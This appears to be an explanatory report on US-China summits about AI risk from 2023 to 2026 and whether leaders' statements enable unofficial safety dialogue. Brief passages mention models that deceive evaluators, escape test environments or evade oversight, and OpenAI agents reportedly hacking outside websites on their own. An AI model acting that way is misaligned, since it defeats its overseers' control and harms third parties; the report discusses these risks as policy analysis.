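# US-China summits on AI risk, and whether they enable unofficial safety work

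## The question, and the kinds of talks involved

Since 2023 the presidents of the United States and China have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence at several summits, three of them in 2026. Their public statements about AI afterwards are usually a few sentences long, and none is a treaty. Some diplomats and researchers think these statements still matter because they affect scholars, scientists and company staff from both countries who don't attend the summits but meet privately to work on AI safety. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control. They argue that if the two presidents have called AI risk a suitable subject for their countries to discuss, a professor in Beijing or an engineer in San Francisco runs less risk by discussing it.

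Sarah Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, said before the September 2026 summit in Washington that the committee was working out how to use "whatever the two presidents say together" to start its own discussion of AI. The committee is a non-profit that runs several unofficial dialogues, and Beran was once the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. Her comments appeared in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a National Public Radio report from the week before the summit. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporter that the best thing the two governments could do was to signal at a high level that both need to address AI safety. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow of the research institute GovAI, wrote that month that signals from leaders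 give "top-cover" for practical engagement, meaning that a superior's visible approval protects those below.

A summit signal here means a public statement or agreement in which the two heads of state indicate what contact their governments want or will tolerate. Beran described a plan and Sacks made a recommendation, but neither reported that an earlier signal had changed what anyone did, which is the claim that needs evidence.

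### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats classify talks by who attends and whom they speak for. Track one talks are between officials who speak for their governments. The first such meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) described it as the first result of the plans Biden and Xi announced after meeting in late 2023. Only officials have the authority to commit their governments or to disclose sensitive information to the other side. But they may not know the subject well, and the two sides may want to discuss different subjects. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the US delegation brought technical experts to Geneva to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of advanced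 chips to China. Four people who attended gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying the Chinese side treated American concern about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the chips.

Track two talks are unofficial talks between scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff, none of whom can make commitments for a government. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). Participants in such meetings normally speak off the record, even when they publish an agreed text at the end. Sacks says that people in these meetings talk more openly about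 sensitive issues and feel no need to reach a public consensus.

Technical detail is harder to discuss safely. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) describe two ways that experts could do harm by sharing it. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with more dangerous abilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model safer by making it easier to steer, but this also makes it more useful to a rival. The other is unintended disclosure of how advanced a country's systems are, which can happen when a participant mentions what a laboratory is working on. Guest and Williams still find many topics that experts can discuss at low risk, including lessons from assessing a model before its release. Some of these topics are technical, such as how to test for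 abilities that would help a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) evade oversight.

Track 1.5 talks fall between the two. They are unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity. Those officials can report arguments directly to their ministries, though they still can't make commitments, and other participants may speak more cautiously around them. Guest and Williams expect the same concerns about technical detail to apply. A clear public example on AI is hard to name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a close case, in which American experts visited Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit, presented work on loss of control at two conferences, and then met researchers, officials and industry representatives in side meetings. Those meetings had roughly the right mix of people but lacked the structure of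 a regular dialogue.

### The risks that both governments call shared

Officials on both sides have described misuse by non-state actors, loss of control, and the use of AI in nuclear command as shared dangers. Misuse is the least contentious, since terrorists or criminals could turn a capable model on either country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government talks announced in May 2026 were meant to keep models away from such people, Domino Theory reported, and Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that joint steps against them require no broad trust. Loss of control means that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it. The Chinese delegation dismissed this concern in 2024, but official Chinese guidance now names models that deceive their evaluators,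 break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. On nuclear command, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivalry complicates all three subjects, because proposals to make AI safer would often also limit or reveal what someone can do with it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap", and the chip controls add to that suspicion. American officials meanwhile accuse Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" US models, which means training their own models on the US models' outputs. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, warn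 that a cycle of such measures and countermeasures could undermine the talks that both governments have agreed to restart.

### The claim as a chain of four links

The claim has four steps: leaders make a statement, people outside government feel able to act on it, they produce something useful, and governments use it. A summit deserves credit for safer AI only if all four happen and the work would have gone worse without the summit. If experts devised an excellent way of testing models without encouragement from any president, that would support the case for unofficial talks but would not be evidence about summits.

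Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, known as a readout, and the two may differ on what the leaders said. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's words in more general terms, about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. Readers at institutes in Washington and Beijing could come away with different ideas of what they are permitted to do. Matching language in both readouts therefore counts in favour of this link. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in both the White House's account and the Chinese one, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported. Silence from one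 side counts against the link, and so does a president who takes the message back. As the September summit closed with an agreement on a channel for AI incidents, Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about America's technical lead, not safety, but a cautious listener might not make the distinction.

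The best evidence that people outside government feel able to act would be their own accounts, such as from a university that approved a trip after a summit, having refused it before, or a company lawyer who stopped objecting. Dates can also help. The link is supported if meetings increase after a signal by more than the existing trend, and weakened if nothing changes or the increase comes first. But the order of events can mislead. South China Morning Post's *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks* reported a surge of informal dialogue in the weeks before the two presidents met in November 2023. The scholars may have been preparing for the leaders' meeting, which would reverse the claimed cause and effect. But news of a coming summit can itself be a signal, in which case the surge would fit the claim.

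Here, a result is useful if someone who did not attend could apply it, such as a shared definition, a procedure for testing a model for dangerous abilities, or a list of early warning signs. Better understanding also counts, though it is harder to observe. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank that runs track two talks, told KPBS that such talks can make policy circles more aware of the other side's red lines and how it reaches decisions. A joint statement is weak evidence by itself, because participants can nearly always agree on general words, which may conceal a disagreement. Kimmel points to Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI. Such shared terms can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. A series of meetings that produced much the same general statements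 every year would count against the link.

Governments' use of unofficial work is probably the hardest thing to establish, because an official text seldom records where its ideas came from. Good evidence would be a specific item from an unofficial meeting that later appears in an official agenda or agreement, along with an official who confirms the source. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says the 2024 nuclear statement was possible only because of years of quiet track two dialogue. But he took part in such dialogue himself, so a negotiator's account would be stronger evidence.

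Beran gives testimony of that better kind, though about military talks in general and not about AI. China cut off direct military discussions after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran says that US officials used track two meetings to float ideas about the level at which talks might resume and the topics they might cover, then negotiated through formal channels. So the US government used track two to pass on its own ideas, not to get new ones. The Geneva talks, however, suggest limits to what track two can do. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had been going for about five years by then, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to lay the groundwork, yet the two delegations arrived wanting to discuss different things.

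### Three views of what a signal is worth

Some people regard the signal as a precondition, especially in China, where universities, research institutes and companies need the state to tolerate sensitive contact with Americans. Kennedy says track two talks need some government support on both sides to work. There is pressure in the United States too. In 2023 a Chinese scholar told a forum that a think-tank contact feared criticism or even attack there for talking about better relations, the South China Morning Post reported.

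Others hold that unofficial work goes on regardless. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which counted 12 track two dialogues between China and the West in the two years after the governments' talks lapsed. Not all of those will have involved Americans, but the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue is older than any presidential discussion of AI.

More sceptical writers think a signal achieves little without agencies to follow it up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that can test models and also has national-security authority and access to top leaders. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

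People's views on official talks seem to depend partly on which kinds of talks they have taken part in. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in track two or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. They rated each topic's importance and the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the thirteen through professional contacts and referrals, so the poll illustrates a disagreement but doesn't measure how common it is.

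## What Chinese and American leaders have agreed about AI, 2023 to 2026

The presidents of the United States and China met six times between November 2023 and November 2026 but never issued a joint text about AI. Their agreements on AI appear in separate readouts and lists of outcomes, or in officials' remarks to reporters. The latest agreement, on military AI, appears only in such remarks.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

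Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House said in its readout that the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety. Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation and did not single out risk. Neither government announced an agenda or a date.

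The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, and ended with no joint statement and no date for a second round. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted to discuss chips. A trade of "chips for safety" could have joined the two subjects, with Washington easing its export controls in return for Beijing accepting stronger safety measures. Scott Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that this idea failed in 2024 and that Washington should reject it again.

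Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ on whether technical experts took part. Singer, a Carnegie fellow who convenes track two dialogues, writes that the US side brought some. Asia Society's analysts write that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" and that generalists from diplomatic and White House offices ran the channel. They identify the American leads as the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither government put its arms control officials in charge.

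That establishes who led the talks, but neither account lists the other delegates. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. The Americans who led the talks had technology portfolios and could have brought specialists, as Singer reports, but none of the offices in charge could test a frontier model or decide what should happen to one. Asia Society's analysts blame this lack of technical capacity and authority for the channel's short life. They say neither the channel nor the envoy's position survived the change of administration in January 2025.

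Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. Both also reported that the leaders wanted military AI developed prudently and responsibly, which is much vaguer. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts still considered the statement on nuclear weapons the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

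The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to it and still use AI to detect an incoming missile or to advise the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and then bring in other nuclear powers. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the aisafetychina newsletter piece that reports his proposals, credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. Others credit track two work, and the order of events is compatible with both explanations. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva.

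### Busan and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to discuss trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the American fact sheet on the meeting, opens with Chinese commitments concerning fentanyl, rare earths, retaliation against US chip companies and access to China's market, none of which concerns AI. In the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among promising fields for cooperation, along with telephone fraud and infectious diseases. He put more effort into a multilateral project on the same trip. Asia Society's analysts report that he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that followed.

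The two governments agreed to resume their dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that on the second day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment. China confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at his daily briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments. He mentioned promoting AI's development and improving its governance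 but named no particular risk.

The White House published its own fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days before Guo spoke. It opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the Chinese also use. But Asia Society's analysts noticed that Washington had issued no statement to match Beijing's announcement of the AI dialogue, and they took this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were unequally prepared. Both governments had confirmed the dialogue by late May, but only Bessent had described its subject, in a television interview.

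Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides were still setting dates for a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington, and that the meeting would be the first such dialogue under Trump.

By then the job had also passed from diplomats to trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was a practical choice, because the trade teams already met often and had the steadiest channel between the two governments. The analysis predicted that the AI talks would therefore lean towards trade matters, including export controls. Sun preferred to keep chips out of the AI talks, and told the news agency AFP that discussing them in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

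### Why AI returned to the agenda in 2026

Much of the pressure came from the threat the newest models posed to computer systems. The American AI company Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the banks to prepare. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. A criminal who obtained either country's model could then attack both countries.

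Chinese experts and officials were making related arguments. That same week the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay that cited Mythos as evidence that managing such risks had become a global problem. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Singer adds that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun testing models for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder described the results as similar to his own company's. In 2024 the Americans had been nearly alone in treating such risks as urgent, but by 2026 an American negotiator could expect some Chinese experts to agree.

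Between the May and November meetings, a different kind of incident drew attention, one that does not require a criminal or terrorist to obtain the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into outside websites on their own, including an Australian government data portal, as AFP recounted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to judge whether Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quotes, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre at Tsinghua, had likewise warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, and had asked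 for a way to communicate about incidents.

When describing the talks in May, Bessent spoke about keeping models from non-state actors. Around the September summit he added autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This change fits the view that the incidents widened the agenda, but doesn't prove it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave AFP a more political explanation, that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China gives him more room to approve talks.

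### Washington, September 2026

The first AI exchange took place during trade negotiations, on the weekend before Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which was in its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel to warn of AI incidents.

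After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted at length in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
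|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
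| Terminology | Both countries will use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two versions use different names but otherwise differ only slightly, in timing and status. Both refer to the "next exchange", which suggests that the governments counted the September meeting as the first. Some reporters read it differently and expected the dialogue to open in November.

The two governments' accounts also differ on terminology. Trump has told his government to use "super intelligence" in all its documents because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". According to the White House, Xi's side agreed to use the phrase as well, for what Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* paraphrases as "applicable technologies". The Chinese list contains no such agreement, and Guo was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental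 dialogue" on 28 September. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything. Read literally, an "SI incident" would therefore exclude the failures of today's agents, which helped to create the demand for a channel, but Trump evidently doesn't mean the term that way. The choice of name probably matters little to anyone deciding whether a meeting on AI safety now has official approval.

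Unlike the Americans, Guo also called the dialogue an important way to make AI benefit everyone, and repeated that China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology. At the APEC summit two months later, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two governments can still hold bilateral talks, but they may not agree on what the talks should lead to.

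The strongest signal of the series came in September, when both governments put the same two commitments in writing within hours of each other. The commitments are modest ones, to exchange views and to set up a line of communication. Berkowitz notes that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan for AFP, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be on each end of the line.

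Neither version mentions scientists, companies, universities or unofficial talks, and the earlier statements on AI also mention only governments and leaders. Other items in the Chinese list name the people responsible. The two economic teams must carry out the trade arrangements, the counter-narcotics and law-enforcement agencies receive credit for recent arrests, and the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The AI item doesn't assign the work to anyone, not even a ministry. If the summit gave permission to people outside government, they have to infer it from the presidents' choice of subject.

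The American side came closest to naming technical work in a speech on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the speech most fully. Officials would need outside help with model evaluation because, as Asia Society's analysts point out, most of the expertise sits in small teams inside the leading AI companies. The quoted remarks do not give those teams a role in the dialogue. But Bessent described the work in more detail than either government had put in writing, and his audience organises unofficial meetings.

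### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the next APEC summit. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its chip rules again, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Beijing called for more coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control in its readout, which did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

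The next day, back in the United States, Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The US broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), published in The Epoch Times, reports that the White House had not yet replied to a request for further comment on the agreement.

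Without a text, the agreement is known only from Bessent's wording, which varied within a single interview. His first version covers any military decision. He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A third version, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, came later in the interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but might be allowed under the third if a person had launched the operation. Nobody has said what "major" means, or whether being "involved" requires a person to decide or only to watch.

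Such gaps matter to people who study the Chinese military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He supports the presidents' understanding, but worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. The United States is also expanding its military's use of AI and drones, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to do so. Bessent's description of the understanding is loose enough that neither country's plans necessarily conflict with it.

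Trump's own account was broader still. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", which he did not tie to the military. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 also reported the remark in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Trump told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Within two days, the American side had therefore described the outcome as a rule about military decisions, as guardrails and as moderate regulation. China's published account supports the general idea of human control shared by the first two descriptions, but it contains no military rule.

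The presidents were able to produce a written text that week when they wanted one. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reported that they also met Vladimir Putin on the day of their meeting, and the three issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence reaffirms an old formula, so it was much easier to agree on than new language about AI would have been, and it does not show that either side refused to put the AI understanding in writing. However, the Lima sentence of 2024 was new language, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima sentence, but the evidence that both leaders accepted the same words is much weaker.

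### The position in early December 2026

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. Neither government is known to have announced one. The Korea Times had guessed in September that the promised exchange would be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and AFP's preview treated that meeting as the occasion for AI safety talks. If they were right, the dialogue's second exchange was part of an hour that also covered trade and other subjects. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the same summits created, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. A separate meeting on AI could have gone unannounced, but the governments did publicise the trade meeting and the September exchange.

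Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and says he has met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue. That makes He Lifeng his counterpart in practice, though Beijing has not publicly named a head for its side. Both men come from the trade talks, which He Lifeng oversees for China along with finance. Asia Society's analysts observed that the Treasury has never been a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the agencies that are. Neither man commands soldiers, which would be a handicap if their governments asked them to turn the Shenzhen understanding into military rules.

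There is no evidence yet that the incident channel works. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was in operation. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times described the two sides as having agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. Both governments had described it in stronger terms in September. Officials have made none of the channel's details public.

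Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral golf club in Miami. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda and regarded the summit as a setting for the Trump-Xi meeting. Neither government has announced an AI item for the meeting. Trade is likely to take up some of the time, since the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sun told The Straits Times that the test of the earlier agreements is whether officials can turn them into working arrangements, so that the presidents no longer have to step into every dispute. For AI, that would mean at least defining an incident and naming an official at each end of the line.

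## How a leader's signal reaches people outside government

Presidents don't address their summit statements on AI to scholars or engineers, but the statements may make these researchers more willing to meet counterparts from the other country, mainly by lowering the risk that they will be punished for it. A researcher who hears that Trump and Xi have agreed to discuss AI risk still has to decide whether to go to such a meeting, and an employer or an official may have to approve. If *b* is what the researcher expects to gain from the meeting, *L* is what they would lose if punished for it, and *p* is the probability of punishment, then going is worthwhile only when *b* > *p* × *L*. Suppose a useful meeting is worth 1 and a ruined career is a loss of 50. The researcher should then go only if the chance of ruin is below 2 per cent, so a small change in *p* can change the decision.

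The person who approves the trip gains almost nothing from somebody else's useful meeting and may share the blame if it goes wrong, so refusing is nearly always safer. A leader's statement can make refusal risky too, because an official who blocks something the leader has publicly endorsed may have to explain why.

### Permission in China

China's public universities operate under party committees, and ministries or local governments oversee them. Some think tanks have even closer ties to the state. Western analysts widely regard the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, and its head, Zhou Bowen, leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety,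 Huh?*, a ChinaTalk interview published as the May 2026 summit began. Many Chinese participants in track two talks work for institutions that the government controls, which makes it easier for their ideas to reach a ministry but harder for them to meet foreigners without permission.

LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) describes several sources of this permission: written rules, "foreign affairs disciplines" that govern dealings with foreigners, and information-security protocols. Policies often tighten as a side effect of domestic politics, such as the anti-corruption campaign, so according to the report, tighter rules don't necessarily mean that Beijing wants to discourage academic ties. Many Chinese scholars in the humanities and social sciences told the researchers that the rules could work against China's own goals for higher education.

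Employers also control travel by keeping passports. Semafor's *China limits state employees' overseas travel* (2025) reported that some teachers, doctors, local officials and government contractors had to hand theirs over. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, doubts that many of these limits came from a clear central order. According to Deccan Herald, he thinks mid-level officials, under closer scrutiny from the central government, were trying to avoid anything that might cause trouble.

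If Liu is right, Xi can widen contact without repealing anything. Once he has said that AI risk is a proper subject to discuss with Americans, a cautious dean can quote him when approving a trip, and the scholar can quote him if somebody objects later. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports a related argument that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made at an event on 6 October, less than two weeks after the Washington summit. Chan said that even a limited official dialogue shows that Beijing has agreed to take part, and that it matters to have a "green light from the top" in China. But he was explaining why official talks matter, and did not say that Chinese scholars had been waiting for such a signal. No Chinese scholar is known to have said publicly that a university approved a meeting because of an AI summit.

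Beijing's signal on AI safety has changed at least once. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that Beijing initially gave the idea of discussing AI safety "the cold shoulder", but later decided it had little to lose by putting the subject on the leaders' agenda. Sheehan adds that in September 2025, people involved in drafting China's AI safety framework told him that the risks were on the agenda but that the government did not yet know what it thought of them. A signal is probably most valuable in such a period, when scholars can't tell which opinions will later be embarrassing. Sheehan also describes groups within the Chinese system who influenced the leadership by promoting these issues until it began to take notice.

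However, Xi's approval of a subject doesn't mean every expert on it can travel. On 26 May, eleven days after Trump left Beijing, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said government agencies had begun to require some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes an informal practice, which started at DeepSeek earlier in the year, of researchers surrendering their passports to their employers. Fortune (2026) notes that academics and executives of state companies have faced such restrictions for years, but their extension to private AI companies is new.

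*China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were already advising top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States in March 2025. These restrictions began before the summit, so the summit can't have caused them. But if the May 2026 agreement had given engineers general permission to meet Americans, the restrictions should have eased, and instead they seem to have spread.

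Formal law tightened on 15 September, a week before Xi left for Washington, when new exit and entry rules widened the grounds on which the state can stop its citizens from leaving. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these grounds now include some violations of export-control and technology rules that could affect national security. Song and Guan, who are lawyers in China, note that the authorities may apply the rules together with existing law on technology exports and data security. An engineer who describes an unpublished method to an American therefore has reason to fear an exit ban as well as a missed promotion.

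Beijing treats highly skilled workers and foreign humanities scholars differently. Hope (2025) writes in *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* that the party has long regarded highly skilled people as a strategic resource of the state, while it courts foreign humanities scholars who might endorse its global ambitions. A summit signal is therefore likely to help a professor of international relations more than someone who trains frontier models, even though the person who trains the models is the one who knows how they fail.

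### What Chinese experts published around the May summit

The best-known Chinese proposals for an AI dialogue came out before China confirmed on 19 May 2026 that there would be one. In aisafetychina's summaries, the articles by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University are dated 11 and 12 May, and the one by his colleague Xiao Qian is dated 12 May. CICIR's essay is dated 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published hers on 14 May, during the visit.

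Their proposals were already detailed. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, and discussions of terminology. Sun wanted the two countries to assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents. CICIR warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective governance.

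Cai was the most explicit about conditions. She favoured exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. But she said the exchange had to be mutual, and that China would not accept a role in compliance or risk-assessment schemes that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a blanket reason to treat scientific exchange and the movement of talent as security threats. Bloomberg's report on the travel restrictions came out twelve days later.

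These writers evidently didn't need a joint announcement to write publicly about AI risk, and others had spoken up months earlier. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume, and in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, that experts stay silent until the presidents speak.

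A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. People knew the visit was coming, and shortly before it the party's official newspaper, *People's Daily*, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share. Chinese scholars read that newspaper for guidance, so they may have taken this as permission before Xi gave his. The experts may also have been trying to influence the summit's agenda. The dates fit both explanations. Publishing an article also requires less permission than meeting an American, since the author doesn't need a passport and an editor can check every sentence.

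The analysis that Cai's centre published after the summit shows little sign of new freedom. Much of Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), dated 25 May, is about chips and how Bessent described the talks. It welcomes the dialogue, but its suggestions for cooperation are more general than those Xiao and Cai had made before the announcement.

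### What restrains American participants

An American professor does not need government permission to discuss AI safety with a Chinese colleague. However, US export controls limit what the professor can share, because disclosing certain technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even in conversation. Published research is generally exempt. Companies face further limits.

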